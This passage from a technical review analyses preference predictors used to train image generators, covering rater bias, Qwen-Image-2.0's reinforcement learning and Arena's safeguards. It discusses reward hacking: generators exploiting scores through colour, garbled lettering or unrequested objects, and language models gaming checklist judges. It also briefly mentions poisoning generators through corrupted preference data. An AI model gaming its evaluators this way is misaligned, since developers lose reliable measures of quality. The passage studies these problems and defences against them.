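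Classifiers of sexual content have a similar problem, because standards differ between cultures and a classifier may flag women's bodies more readily than men's. The skin measurement doesn't depend on a judgement of what is sexual, and it gave a similar ratio between the sexes, which makes the finding on PickScore more credible. However, it also counts bare skin that isn't necessarily sexualised, such as in a beach scene.

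### Whose taste the data record

Raters rarely represent a generator's users. In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) traced the ratings behind a version of the LAION aesthetic predictor to members of an English-language photography competition site and two groups of AI enthusiasts, one with 294 members and the other with 18. In a large web collection, images with captions that mentioned women were more likely than chance to get a score of at least 6.5 out of 10 from the predictor, while those with captions that mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people were less likely than chance to do so. This doesn't show that the predictor responds to gender, because photographs captioned "woman" may more often be posed portraits.

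Quality checks can narrow the range of tastes further. *Position* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) reports that 89% of HPSv3's raters were between 18 and 40, and that they had to reach 80% agreement with professional artists to qualify. Training used only pairs on which confidence in the raters' agreement exceeded 95%, which also removes the choices of people with unusual taste.

The gender that raters favour can also differ between datasets. Cai and colleagues examined raters' choices between pictures of a man and a woman doing the same activity. Raters favoured the men for 18 of 26 activities in HPDv2, the dataset used to train HPSv2, and the women for 11 of 18 in Pick-a-Pic. The second count is close to even, but *Smoothed Preference Optimization via ReNoise Inversion for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2025) warns that stereotypes in Pick-a-Pic may lead to overly feminised images for neutral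 prompts.

Bias can also be deliberate. Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Alignment Illusion* that someone can plant errors in a generator by corrupting preference data.

### Should preference data simply record preference?

One defence of these biases is that a preference predictor is supposed to learn what people prefer. If most people like attractive faces, a generator that draws them gives most users what they want. Some developers, including those of Qwen-Image-2.0, deliberately reward attractive faces. Guo and colleagues accept that predictors do what their makers claim, but they object to letting the average preference override what a particular user asks for.

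They tested this by rewriting 300 ordinary captions to ask for qualities that rating guidelines call bad, such as poor lighting, clashing colours or unpleasant emotions. They generated one image from each original caption and one from its rewritten version, then gave each scorer both images and the rewritten caption. A vision-language model that agreed well with human judges had already picked the image that better matched the rewritten caption. HPSv3 gave that image the higher score only 38% of the time, compared with 57% for HPSv2.1, 76% for ImageReward, 85% for PickScore and 91% for plain CLIP. The better match was almost always the deliberately unattractive image, so the test can't distinguish a scorer that rewards matching the prompt from one that scores unattractive images highly whatever the prompt.

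In a more tightly controlled test, Guo and colleagues edited happy faces to look angry, fearful or sad while trying to keep everything else the same. When the prompt asked for the negative emotion, HPSv3 chose the right face 19% of the time for anger, 32% for fear and 44% for sadness. BLIP, the image-and-text model that ImageReward started from, scored 96%, 79% and 95%. General models can therefore recognise these expressions, so HPSv3's low accuracy probably reflects the preferences it learned.

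This also affected DanceFlux, a version of FLUX.1-dev trained by group-based reinforcement learning on HPSv2.1 and CLIP scores. BLIP scored how well each model's faces showed the requested emotion, from 0 to 1. DanceFlux scored lower than FLUX.1-dev for anger (0.27 against 0.51), fear (0.33 against 0.50) and sadness (0.36 against 0.48), but higher for happiness (0.61 against 0.50). There were only 30 prompts for each emotion, but the drop for anger is large.

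The reply therefore works best when the prompt doesn't specify the face's expression or attractiveness. It fails when the user has asked for an angry or unattractive face, unless raters would still choose the smiling or pretty one. Guo and colleagues' judges decided which image matched the text, not which they preferred, so we don't know which face raters would choose. If they would choose the face the user asked for, HPSv3 mispredicts their choice because it applies a pattern learned from ordinary prompts to prompts where it doesn't hold.

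Even with an open prompt, training a generator to maximise a recorded preference can exaggerate that preference. If 60% of people prefer a younger face and 40% an older one, a generator trained only to maximise the score would draw the younger face every time.

### Correcting the score

Mannering and colleagues propose that attractiveness should affect the score only when the prompt asks for it. For other prompts, they replace the score $S$ with

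$$\hat S=S+\beta_0A+\beta_1,$$

where $A$ is the estimated attractiveness of the face. They choose the two constants to minimise

$$\|S-\hat S\|^2+\lambda\,I(A;\hat S).$$

The first term keeps the new scores close to the old ones. The second is the mutual information, which is zero if knowing a face's attractiveness reveals nothing about its score. Suppose $\beta_0$ is −2 and $\beta_1$ is 0. An image with a score of 9 and an attractiveness of 0.9 then gets a new score of 7.2, as does one with a score of 8 and an attractiveness of 0.4.

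The researchers fitted the constants on 1,000 images from each of five generators and tested them on another 9,000. For HPSv3 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correction reduced the correlation between score and attractiveness from 0.33 to 0.09, and the correlation also fell for every other combination of predictor and generator. But the researchers did not train a generator on the corrected scores. If well-drawn faces also look more attractive, the correction penalises good drawing. A generator could also raise the corrected score by producing faces that people find attractive but the attractiveness network does not rate as attractive.

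Other methods reward variety directly. *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (Onoda, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) scores a set of images for each perceived-race category and adds up the highest score in each, so a good image from a missing category raises the total much more than a second one from a category already covered. According to three automatic evaluators, this improved coverage on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and, to a lesser extent, on FLUX.1-dev without loss of image quality. *HoloFair* (2026) uses a reward for demographic balance and also reports fairer results. Both methods train on automatic judgements of how people look, so a generator could raise its reward by changing the features those judgements depend on without making its images look more diverse to people.

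## Qwen-Image-2.0: ratings against comparisons in a production system

Qwen-Image-2.0 is Alibaba's flow model for generating images from text and editing existing ones. *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, June 2026) describes how the Qwen team trained it by reinforcement learning at production scale. The team used five predictors, and deliberately rewarded attractive faces with one of them. The predictors ran as separate online services, so the generator could keep running while they scored its images. Training changed all of the generator's parameters, whereas most earlier studies had trained only a small set of added weights. Alibaba has since opened a successor, Qwen-Image-3.0, to all users, according to 华尔街见闻's *阿里云：Qwen-Image-3.0正式上线千问AI平台，权威榜单国内第一*.

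### Five predictors for two tasks

The team trained two copies of the generator, one for each task.

| Task | Predictor | What raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| Text to image | Prompt faithfulness | The right objects in the right number, then their attributes, positions and actions |
| Text to image | Aesthetics | Composition, lighting and texture |
| Text to image | Portraits | Attractive faces, correct anatomy, realistic skin and hair |
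| Editing | Instruction following | The requested change, in a picture that still makes sense |
| Editing | Face identity | A face that still belongs to the same person |

The first four predictors are Qwen vision-language models fine-tuned on human judgements, and they reason before giving a score. The face predictor instead compares numerical representations of the two faces, because a vision-language model missed subtle changes in identity.

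The team layered the three text-to-image predictors in the order of the table. Faithfulness comes first because a picture that ignores its prompt has failed, however good it looks. The aesthetics predictor then improves the texture of pictures that match their prompts, and the portrait predictor adds what general aesthetics misses in pictures of people. The portrait predictor's raters judged facial attractiveness directly. More attractive faces are therefore one of the goals here, whereas Mannering and colleagues found them to be an unintended bias of other predictors. The team reports no test of whether the faces also changed in age, gender or race.

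The layers describe how the team designed the reward, but the formula simply adds the predictors up. For image $i$ in a group, the advantage is

$$A_i=\sum_k w_k\,\frac{R_{k,i}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k},$$

where $R_{k,i}$ is the score from predictor $k$, $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are that predictor's mean and spread within the group, and the weights $w_k$ add up to 1. Portrait prompts give more weight to the portrait predictor, and prompts that ask for lettering give more to faithfulness.

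Rescaling each predictor's scores separately prevents a predictor with a wide range from dominating, but it also makes trivial differences count as much as large ones. Suppose four images score 4.00, 4.01, 4.02 and 4.03 for faithfulness and 5, 4, 3 and 2 for aesthetics. With equal weights, the two sets of advantages cancel exactly and the generator learns nothing from the group, although the first image is far more beautiful and matches the prompt almost as well as the others.

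### Turning five probabilities into one reward

The vision-language predictors answer with a whole number from 1 to 5. Instead of using that number, the team takes the probability $p(s)$ that the model gives to each possible score $s$ and calculates the average:

$$R=\sum_{s=1}^{5} s\,p(s).$$

If the probabilities for 1 to 5 are 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2, the reward is 0.2 + 0.6 + 2.0 + 1.0 = 3.8. The most probable single answer is 4.

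Jin, Cai and colleagues (2026), from another Alibaba image team, point out in *Z-Reward* that with a single answer, images at 3.8 and 4.2 would both get a 4, and group-based training would give them the same advantage. When they trained their own predictor by GRPO, it agreed with people more often if they calculated its training reward from the expected score instead of the written one.

The average hides uncertainty. A predictor that assigns a probability of 0.7 to a rating of 5 and 0.3 to a rating of 1 also produces an average of 3.8, despite the substantial chance that the image is terrible.

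### Alibaba's test of ratings and pairs

A predictor that scores one image at a time can learn from either ratings or comparisons. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned one vision-language model on ratings, using the squared error, and another of the same kind on pairwise comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry loss. Both datasets concerned aesthetics and texture, and their images came from the same pool of generators. The team then trained the image generator with each predictor and judged that the ratings led to finer texture and fewer artifacts. It chose ratings for all its vision-language predictors.

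Qwen-Image-2.0 explains that a rating records how good an image is, while a comparison records only which of two is better. That is true of a single judgement. If one pair deserves a 5 and a 4 and another a 5 and a 1, a comparison records the same result for both. But the generator does not receive all of this extra information. The advantage formula subtracts the group's mean, so it makes no difference to the update whether a group's images are all good or all bad. The update depends only on the relative sizes of the gaps between their scores.

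The evidence is also thin. It consists of example pictures for three prompts (an autumn hillside, a lighthouse and a doctor), with no human vote on the two trained generators and no accuracy figures for the two predictors. The team says its test isolates the effect of the training method, but the datasets differed in other ways:

- For the ratings, the team took prompts from portrait photographs and reworded them. Raters scored quality and fidelity separately, each from 1 to 5.
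- For the pairs, raters followed a strict order of priority, with match to the prompt first, then distorted structure, then texture, then aesthetic appeal.

A rater therefore had to choose the plainer of two pictures if the prettier one missed a detail of the prompt. The team says that strong generators usually follow the prompt and get the structure right, so most choices depended on texture and appeal, but it doesn't report how many. The result may reflect these instructions as much as any general difference between ratings and comparisons.

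### The case for comparisons

Ratings and comparisons are both noisy, but in different cases. *SoliReward* (2025), which concerns predictors for video, notes that raters have to choose arbitrarily between two candidates that are about equally good, and that ratings become unreliable at the border between one score and the next. *PosterReward* (2026) objects to labelled scores because they introduce the annotators' biases, but also finds that predictors which compare images in pairs need too much computation for reinforcement learning.

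Part of the dispute comes from confusing how people judge the images with how many images the predictor takes as input at once. A predictor fitted to pairs can still score a single image, as ImageReward does. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) recommends single-image scores for practical work because developers can use them to filter images or set a threshold. Alibaba's test varied how people judged the images, but both of its predictors scored images one at a time.

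*ReinDriveGen* (2026) used generated driving scenes to test the other question, whether a predictor works better when it sees two images together or scores each alone. Both predictors used the same frozen image network. The one that saw two images was more accurate and trained more stably. *Kandinsky 5.0* (2025), a report on another family of image and video generators, likewise cites evidence that predictors give better feedback when they compare two images. These results are compatible with Alibaba's finding, since people's ratings could be the better training data even if predictors work better when they see two images.

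Developers can also combine ratings with comparisons. Jin and colleagues' raters first scored each image, using 15 to 20 example images for each score level as a guide. They then compared images that had the same prompt and the same score, and moved them up or down by half a point where they saw a difference. The predictor learned both the scores and the gaps between them.

Jin and colleagues avoided the Bradley–Terry loss because it keeps falling as the predictor widens the gap between two images' scores. Suppose people rate two images 4.5 and 4.0. The loss is 0.47 if the predictor reproduces that gap, but only 0.02 if it scores them 5 and 1. Split votes on similar pairs would limit the gap, but it may keep growing if each pair gets only one vote. *Think Before You Score* reports that training with a Bradley–Terry reward pushed the preferred and rejected images towards opposite ends of the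 scale. It therefore stops rewarding the predictor for widening the gap beyond a fixed margin. On the text-to-image part of Multimodal RewardBench 2, training this way on about 4,000 pairs raised accuracy from 65.8% to 67.9% for a predictor already trained on scores.

Jin and colleagues then trained a generator by reward backpropagation and asked professional annotators to compare it blind with the original on 400 prompts. The trained version's share of the votes was 41.3 percentage points higher than the original's. This is better evidence for a predictor based on ratings than Alibaba's three example prompts, though the test didn't include a generator trained on comparisons alone.

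### Pref-GRPO: win rates as rewards

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, use comparisons during the generator's training. For each prompt, the generator makes a group of $G$ images, and a predictor picks the better image in every possible pair. An image's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins:

$$w_i=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbb{1}(i\succ j),$$

where $\mathbb{1}(i\succ j)$ is 1 if image $i$ beats image $j$ and 0 otherwise. In a group of eight, an image that wins five of its seven comparisons gets 0.71. Training then turns the win rates into advantages in the usual way.

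Wang and colleagues start from a problem familiar from Flow-GRPO. When a group's scores have a small spread, dividing by that spread magnifies trivial differences between them. They call the result an illusory advantage. Win rates range from 0 to 1, so they are more spread out than the scores.

The larger spread can't be the whole explanation, because dividing by the standard deviation removes it. In the earlier example, scores of 0.70, 0.71, 0.72 and 0.73 gave advantages from −1.34 to 1.34. If comparisons put those four images in the same order, their win rates are 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1, and the advantages are the same. Win rates change the advantages when the gaps between scores are uneven. With scores of 0.70, 0.71, 0.72 and 0.90, the last image has an advantage of 1.73 and the other three are all negative. Using win rates instead lowers the last image's advantage to 1.34 and makes the third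 image's positive. This reduces the influence of a single high-scoring image, whether it is overrated or excellent.

Wang and colleagues also calculated win rates from UnifiedReward's ordinary scores, to separate the effect of win rates from that of the predictor. They trained FLUX.1-dev with each reward. In their own benchmark, UniGenBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro checks whether each image satisfies its prompt.

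| Reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.3 | 62.9 | 22.42 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.6 | 67.3 | 22.88 |
| Win rates from the same scores | 64.3 | 68.1 | 22.91 |
| Win rates from direct comparisons | 69.5 | 70.5 | 23.02 |

Training on the raw scores gradually made the pictures unnaturally dark. Training on win rates computed from the same scores greatly reduced this darkening, which is good evidence that the form of the reward matters. But win rates account for only 0.7 of the 5.8 points that Pref-GRPO gained on UniGenBench over the raw scores. The rest came with a different predictor, UnifiedReward-Think, which reasons before choosing. The reasoning version of UnifiedReward was also more accurate than the ordinary one in the tests that *Auto-Rubric as Reward* reports, so a better predictor may explain much of the gain. All the measures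 are automatic, with no human votes on the trained generators' images.

Reversing one comparison in ten at random lowered the UniGenBench score only to 67.9, so the method tolerates random errors. It has no protection against consistent errors, however. For example, if the predictor always prefers the darker of two pictures, the darkest picture wins every comparison.

Comparisons take more computation than ratings. With groups of eight images, scoring took 7 seconds per training step with comparisons and 3 with ratings. With groups of 16, it took 22 seconds with comparisons and 5 with ratings. A group of 24, as in the original Flow-GRPO, would need 276 comparisons instead of 24 ratings.

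### Choosing prompts, steps and guidance

Alibaba's team also used its predictors to select prompts before training. The original generator made a group of images for each candidate prompt, and the team kept the prompt only if the gap between the highest and lowest reward exceeded a threshold. If the threshold were 0.5, a prompt with rewards from 3.1 to 4.4 would stay and one with rewards from 4.5 to 4.6 would go. This removes prompts on which the generator always succeeds or always fails, where the advantages would mostly magnify noise. The gap depends on only two images, so one badly misjudged image can keep a useless prompt in the set. Because the filter runs before training, it also can't catch prompts whose images become more alike later.

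Updating the generator on all 40 denoising steps led to reward hacking within a few rounds, so the team trained on only some of them, mainly the early, noisy steps that determine the layout. This fits Shen and colleagues' suspicion that late steps make it easy to raise a score through colour alone.

Xu and colleagues also compared three ways of using classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates the prompt's effect:

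- With guidance both when making the images and when updating the generator, training became unstable and the pictures collapsed.
- With no guidance at all, as in DiffusionNFT, the rewards rose, but the generator forgot artistic styles and what celebrities look like.
- With guidance only when making the images, training stayed stable and the generator kept this knowledge.

With the third option, the predictors score pictures of the quality that users would see, while the update changes only the prediction made with the prompt. This option also needs less computation. The published evidence is again a set of example pictures.

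The earlier *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, May 2026) adds that the team changed the predictors' weights during training to prevent any one quality from dominating. It also describes a system that collects failures from tests and users, identifies the likely cause of each, and automatically adjusts the rewards if the cause lies in the reinforcement learning.

### One model from two, without a predictor

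Reinforcement learning produced two specialists, and a generator trained for one task may get worse at the other. The team combined them by distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate one or more teachers. The student starts as a copy of the original generator and trains as follows:

1. Give the student a prompt or an editing task and let it generate a picture, saving the partly denoised image at every step.
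2. Show each of these images to the teacher for that task, and record the direction it predicts.
3. Adjust the student to bring its own predictions closer to the teacher's.

The loss is the squared difference, added up over the $N$ steps:

$$L=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{n=1}^{N}\|v_{\text{student}}(x_{t_n})-v_{\text{teacher}}(x_{t_n})\|^2\right].$$

Here $x_{t_n}$ is the image at step $n$ of the student's own path. Training only on the teacher's paths would give the student no examples of how to recover from its own mistakes.

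Xu and colleagues justify the loss with a theorem that bounds the distance between the distributions of the student's and teacher's finished pictures. The bound is the root-mean-square difference between their predictions, multiplied by $\exp(\int_0^1 L_t\,dt)$, where $L_t$ measures how sharply the teacher's prediction can change when the noisy image changes slightly. The multiplier doesn't depend on the student, so reducing the loss reduces the bound. But the multiplier can be large. If $L_t$ is 5 throughout, it is about 148, and the theorem guarantees little unless the predictions match very closely.

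This stage doesn't use a reward predictor, so the student has no score to exploit. It can still learn whatever the teachers learned by exploiting their scores, and it does learn to produce the same kinds of faces as they do. The teachers use guidance when they predict and the student doesn't, so the student also learns to produce guided pictures without the extra calculation.

The team compared the result with a single generator trained by reinforcement learning on both tasks at once. That generator also improved on the original, but in the example pictures it lost some detail and sometimes changed a person's face when editing.

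### Gains in automatic scores and human votes

| Measure | Before | After | Gain | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-Bench | 55.23 | 57.84 | 2.61 | An automatic judge |
| Text-to-image Elo | 1,115 | 1,193 | 78 | Human voters |
| Editing Elo | 1,256 | 1,349 | 93 | Human voters |

Q-Judger, the model that scores images for Qwen-Image-Bench, was trained on human judgements, with more than 130,000 images labelled by 80 professional artists, so the 2.61-point gain reflects human opinion only indirectly. Some of the people who built the benchmark also worked on Qwen-Image-2.0. The largest gains were in creative generation (6.72 points) and real-world fidelity (4.29), and the smallest was in aesthetics (1.57), although the team had trained a predictor specifically for aesthetics.

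The Elo ratings come from people who chose between two pictures made by competing, unnamed models. Under the standard Elo formula, a 78-point lead means winning about 61% of votes, and a 93-point lead means winning about 63%. These gains are moderate but useful for a generator that was already strong. The text-to-image rating rose in all eight prompt categories.

The votes compare the generator before and after the whole procedure, so they can't show how much the ratings, the prompt filter or the distillation contributed. They also can't show whether the faces improved in quality or only became more attractive, since people in Mannering and colleagues' experiment also favoured attractive faces when asked to judge quality.

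## The Arena experiments: five million votes and checks against exploitation

Arena is a website where people enter a prompt, see pictures from two unnamed generators and vote for the better one. The votes give each generator an Elo rating on a public leaderboard. Ban and colleagues, who work for the company that runs the site, fitted a predictor to about five million of these votes. They used it to train two open generators, FLUX.2-dev and Ideogram-4, and published the results in October 2026.

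### Fitting the predictor

The votes date from April 2025 to June 2026 and cover pictures from more than 100 generators. Arena's voters are ordinary users, not trained raters like those who worked on ImageReward. The researchers therefore removed votes by careless voters and votes on low-quality prompts, but they don't explain how they identified either.

The predictor is built on Qwen3.6-27B, a vision-language model with 27 billion parameters. One added layer turns the model's internal representation of the prompt and picture into a score. Training applies the Bradley–Terry loss to each vote and goes through the votes only once, so the predictor has little chance to memorise them.

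During fitting, each picture's brightness, contrast and saturation are randomly changed by up to 5%, its hue is shifted slightly, and each pixel gets noise of about one step on the 0 to 255 scale. If the winning picture in a pair was 2% brighter than the loser, these changes often reverse the difference, so the predictor can't rely on it. This should make the score less sensitive to tiny changes that a generator could exploit. Like Kim and Sim's method, the random changes do little against a broad preference for strong colours. Ban and colleagues did not test a predictor fitted without them, and they don't report how often theirs predicts new votes correctly.

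### Training on the predictor alone

The Arena experiments trained FLUX.2-dev with DiffusionNFT, which moves the generator towards its high-scoring pictures and away from its low-scoring ones. The 10,000 training prompts came from Arena's users. One run used only the new predictor's score as the reward, and another used only PickScore. In both runs the score kept rising, while the quality of the pictures soon levelled off and then fell.

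Another AI model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, judged quality. For each of 1,000 new prompts, it compared a picture from the trained generator with one from the original, using written criteria such as match to the prompt, lettering and overall quality. It judged each pair in both orders. The trained generator got a full win if its picture won in both orders and half a win if it won in only one, so a win rate of 50% means no change. The researchers tested each generator five times during training and reported its best result.

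With the Arena predictor, the best win rate was 50.7% (95% interval 48.0% to 53.3%), so a predictor fitted to five million votes brought no measurable improvement on its own. With PickScore, it was 46.1% (43.4% to 48.7%). On match to the prompt alone, both runs fell below 50% and kept getting worse, while the Arena run stayed at or above 50% on general quality. Ban and colleagues explain that a single score lets better looks make up for missing content. With GPT-5.4 as a second judge, the win rates were 41.7% for the Arena run and 51.7% for the PickScore run. Neither predictor clearly helped under either judge, and the two judges ranked the predictors in opposite order.

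The votes may be part of the cause. *Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 leading generators on 310 long prompts from Arena, averaging about 430 words each. HunyuanImage 3.0 ranked 15th on Arena's leaderboard and Recraft V4 ranked 29th, but Recraft came fourth of the 11 at following these prompts and HunyuanImage came tenth. Few voters would check every detail of prompts this long, so a predictor can predict votes correctly and still train a generator to leave out details the prompt asked for.

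Ban and colleagues did not have people vote on the generators from these two runs. Arena's users might have liked pictures that Gemini marked down for missing details, and the result would then reflect two different standards rather than reward hacking. Some evidence suggests that people would have agreed with Gemini. *Arena-T2I Hard* reports 1,899 human votes on versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and in all six comparisons people and an earlier Gemini model preferred the same version. In one comparison, a version trained with PickScore and a checklist received 56.2% of votes against one trained with PickScore alone.

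### A checklist of what the prompt requests

The first safeguard is a rubric reward for faithfulness to the prompt. Before training, Gemini 3 Pro turned each prompt into yes-or-no questions, 18 on average. During training, Qwen3.6-27B answered them for every picture, and the share of "yes" answers was the reward.

Some questions depend on others. One prompt asked for a colouring-book page with a symmetrical mandala made of moons, tiny skulls, cassettes and keys, which gave 16 questions. If the picture has no skulls, the questions about whether they are tiny and whether they belong to the mandala automatically count as "no". The reward is then at most 13/16, or 0.81. If the mandala itself is missing, eight questions fail and the reward is at most 0.50. Leaving out the main subject therefore lowers the reward more than missing a detail, although every question has the same weight. *Arena-T2I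 Hard* reports that a generator trained without these dependencies won only 45.8% of comparisons with the one trained on the full method.

The answers are fairly reliable. An earlier version of the judge, Qwen3.5-27B, agreed with a human annotator on 91.9% of 1,810 questions. At that rate, a picture with 18 questions still gets one or two wrong answers.

A generator can also exploit the checklist. One prompt asked for children's toys to appear only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. A generator trained on preference and faithfulness added a solid wooden horse on the table, which made the toys easier to recognise. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) studies the same problem in language models, which can learn to get high marks from the judge that applies the checklist. It measures how many criteria the training judge marks as met but a stronger judge marks as unmet. Ban and colleagues report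 no such figure, and they acknowledge that no human checked the questions.

### A second checklist for strict prompts

To discourage unrequested additions, the researchers added a checklist of constraints, with questions such as whether the background is plain and whether the picture is free of prominent objects that the prompt didn't mention. These questions make sense only if the user wants nothing extra, so Gemini 3.1 Pro classified each prompt's intent as strict, neutral or open. The constraint reward applies only to the 3,140 strict prompts. For example, "Top down pixel trader space ship with no background" is strict, while "cat in red moccasins" is open. When the researchers applied the constraints to every prompt, the generator sometimes reduced harmless scenery to a flat white background.

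Two of the researchers labelled 400 other prompts by hand and agreed with the classifier about whether the intent was strict in 89.5% of cases. Of the 120 prompts that the classifier called strict, they considered 20 neutral or open. About one in six strict labels may therefore penalise additions that the user would have accepted.

### Detectors and the veto

After training the generator with the predictor and both checklists, Ban and colleagues examined 205 failures and found two recurring exploits. The generator added garbled or unrequested lettering, and it made pictures look more like photographs when the prompt asked for another style, such as a storybook illustration. The researchers wrote a question for each exploit and had Qwen3.6-27B answer it during training. The model answers the lettering question for every picture, but the style question only if the prompt specifies a style other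 than photography. To judge style, it compares the picture with one the original generator made for the same prompt.

The detectors' answers can cancel a preference reward but never add to it. For each type of reward, the researchers first subtract the batch's average and divide by its standard deviation. With $z$ as the rescaled preference score, the veto is

$$\bar z = z - v\,\max(z,0),$$

where $v$ is 1 if a relevant detector flags the picture and 0 otherwise. A flagged picture with a preference advantage of +1.5 gets $1.5-1.5=0$. One with −0.5 stays at −0.5, because it had no advantage to lose. The total reward is

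$$R=\bar z+z_{\text{faith}}+g\,z_{\text{constr}},$$

where $g$ is 1 for strict prompts and 0 for all others. If the first picture also has +0.4 for faithfulness and +0.2 for constraints, the veto lowers its total from 2.1 to 0.6.

An unflagged picture keeps its score and gets no bonus. If there were a bonus, the generator could raise its reward by avoiding all lettering or by making every illustration less photographic than the original's, whether or not the pictures improved. Adding the detectors' results to the reward could also penalise a false alarm far more than a veto does, since a veto can't take away more than the preference score gave. If a detector cleared 99% of the pictures in a batch and its results were rescaled like the other rewards, each cleared picture would get +0.1 and each flagged one about −10, which would outweigh everything else.

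However, the veto's effect depends on where zero lies. Suppose the four pictures for a prompt have preference scores of −0.2, −0.5, −0.9 and −1.2, and the first contains garbled lettering. The veto doesn't change the first picture's score because it is already negative. If the other rewards are equal, that picture is still the best of its group, so training makes it more likely. Arena's votes compare only pictures for the same prompt, so it is also partly arbitrary which prompts fall below the batch average.

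*CARE* (2026), a method for language models, uses a stricter veto that multiplies the whole reward by zero if the output breaks a rule against exploits. If rewards are never negative, such an output always gets the lowest possible reward.

### Averaging two trained generators

Training with the detectors produced a second version of FLUX.2-dev. Both versions consist of the original generator plus a small set of added weights, so the researchers could combine them by averaging the changes. If a weight is 0.4 higher than the original in one version and 0.2 higher in the other, it is 0.3 higher in the combined generator.

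The two versions often failed on different prompts. Of the 1,000 test prompts, the version without detectors clearly lost to the original generator on 204 and the version with detectors on 234, but both lost on only 92. The average of the two won on many of these prompts, with a win rate of 56% where only the version without detectors had lost, 40% where only the version with detectors had lost, and 30% where both had.

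Averaging also halves any change that only one version made. Clark and colleagues had found that shrinking the added weights reduced the damage from exploiting a predictor, so part of the benefit of averaging may come from this shrinking. Ban and colleagues did not test this by shrinking the weights of a single version.

### How much each safeguard added

The table shows win rates against the original FLUX.2-dev. Each row adds one component to the row above, and the last row averages the generators from the two rows before it.

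| Training reward | Gemini, Arena predictor | Gemini, PickScore | GPT-5.4, Arena predictor | GPT-5.4, PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference alone | 50.7% | 46.1% | 41.7% | 51.7% |
| + faithfulness checklist | 58.9% | 57.7% | 55.7% | 53.7% |
| + constraints for strict prompts | 64.2% | 58.1% | 56.1% | 61.1% |
| + detectors with veto | 63.5% | 57.1% | 56.7% | 58.5% |
| Average of the last two generators | 66.0% | 62.6% | 57.2% | 62.3% |

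The faithfulness checklist helped in all four columns, but only when combined with a preference predictor. Used alone, it had a win rate of 36.6% with Gemini as the judge. The constraint checklist helped clearly in two columns and hardly at all in the other two.

The detectors did not raise the overall win rate, but clean lettering decided 9% of the wins with detectors and 3% without. Ban and colleagues don't report how often the trained generator still produced garbled lettering or unwanted photographs, which would be the most direct test of the detectors.

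They also tested four design choices, again with Gemini as the judge.

| Design choice | Arena predictor: without | Arena predictor: with | PickScore: without | PickScore: with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints only for strict prompts | 60.5% | 64.2% | 52.0% | 58.1% |
| Detectors only where relevant | 55.9% | 63.5% | 57.0% | 57.1% |
| Veto instead of an added reward | 52.6% | 63.5% | 41.9% | 57.1% |
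| Averaging two recipes instead of two stages of one run | 64.4% | 66.0% | 56.1% | 62.6% |

The veto made the largest difference with both predictors. Each figure has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points, which doesn't include variation between training runs, because the researchers trained each version only once. They also used the same 1,000 prompts to choose the best of five checkpoints and to measure the results, which makes all the figures slightly too high.

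On 791 prompts from another source, the averaged generator still won 60.1% of comparisons, but the constraint checklist only raised the win rate from 55.6% to 56.3%. Ban and colleagues suggest that these prompts are simpler and leave less room for improvement.

Training the predictor on more votes helped, but most of the gain came from the first 2% of them. FLUX.2-dev had a win rate of 53.7% when trained with the two checklists and an early version of the predictor based on only 10,000 votes. The win rate was 60.7% with 100,000 votes, 61.1% with 500,000 and 64.2% with the full set.

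### Results on the leaderboard

People then judged the trained generators in blind votes on Arena.

| Generator | Elo before | Elo after | Gain | Expected share of votes against the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | 1,133 ± 14 | 1,202 ± 13 | 69 | 60% |
| Ideogram-4 | 1,204 ± 4 | 1,224 ± 13 | 20 | 53% |

If the errors are independent, FLUX.2-dev gained between about 50 and 88 points, which is a solid improvement. Ideogram-4 gained between about 6 and 33, so its improvement could be very small. FLUX.2-dev had already reached 1,190 without detectors or averaging, so the votes are not clear evidence that these two steps helped.

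Ban and colleagues saw no clear exploits in Ideogram-4 and trained it without detectors, so its result is not evidence about the veto. They found that training could damage its lettering, so they added a reward for rendering the requested text correctly. Even with this reward, training on the Arena predictor without the checklists gave a win rate of only 26.6%, as judged by Gemini, compared with 55.3% with the checklists. A flawed reward may do more harm to a generator that starts out better, though two generators are too few to establish this.

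FLUX.2-dev's starting score of 1,133 comes from a copy of the generator that Ban and colleagues ran themselves. On its leaderboard of June 5, Arena (2026) gave what appears to be the same generator 1,150 ± 5. That table omits model names, but OpenEnvision Lab's *Multimodal Arena* (2026), a copy of the February leaderboard, lists FLUX.2 Dev with the same score. The trained version scored 69 points above Ban and colleagues' own copy and 52 above the public entry. The 69-point gain is the fairer measure of the training because they ran both versions with the same settings. But the two copies of the untrained generator differ by 17 points, almost as much as Ideogram-4's whole gain, and Ban and colleagues report no score for their own copy of the untrained Ideogram-4.

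On September 4, the trained Ideogram-4 scored higher than every open model on the leaderboard. By November 29, Arena (2026) listed Qwen-Image-2.1 as the best open model for art prompts.

### One platform for training and testing

Arena supplied the training prompts, the final evaluation and the votes used to train the predictor. The Elo gains therefore show that the generators got better at producing images Arena's users like, on the kinds of prompt those users write. If the voters favour attractive faces, as people did in Mannering and colleagues' experiment, the predictor can learn this bias, and generators that share it will score higher on the leaderboard. The PickScore runs offer some reassurance, because they improved FLUX.2-dev without using Arena's votes. But Gemini and GPT-5.4 judged those runs, and Ban and colleagues report no separate Elo rating for them.

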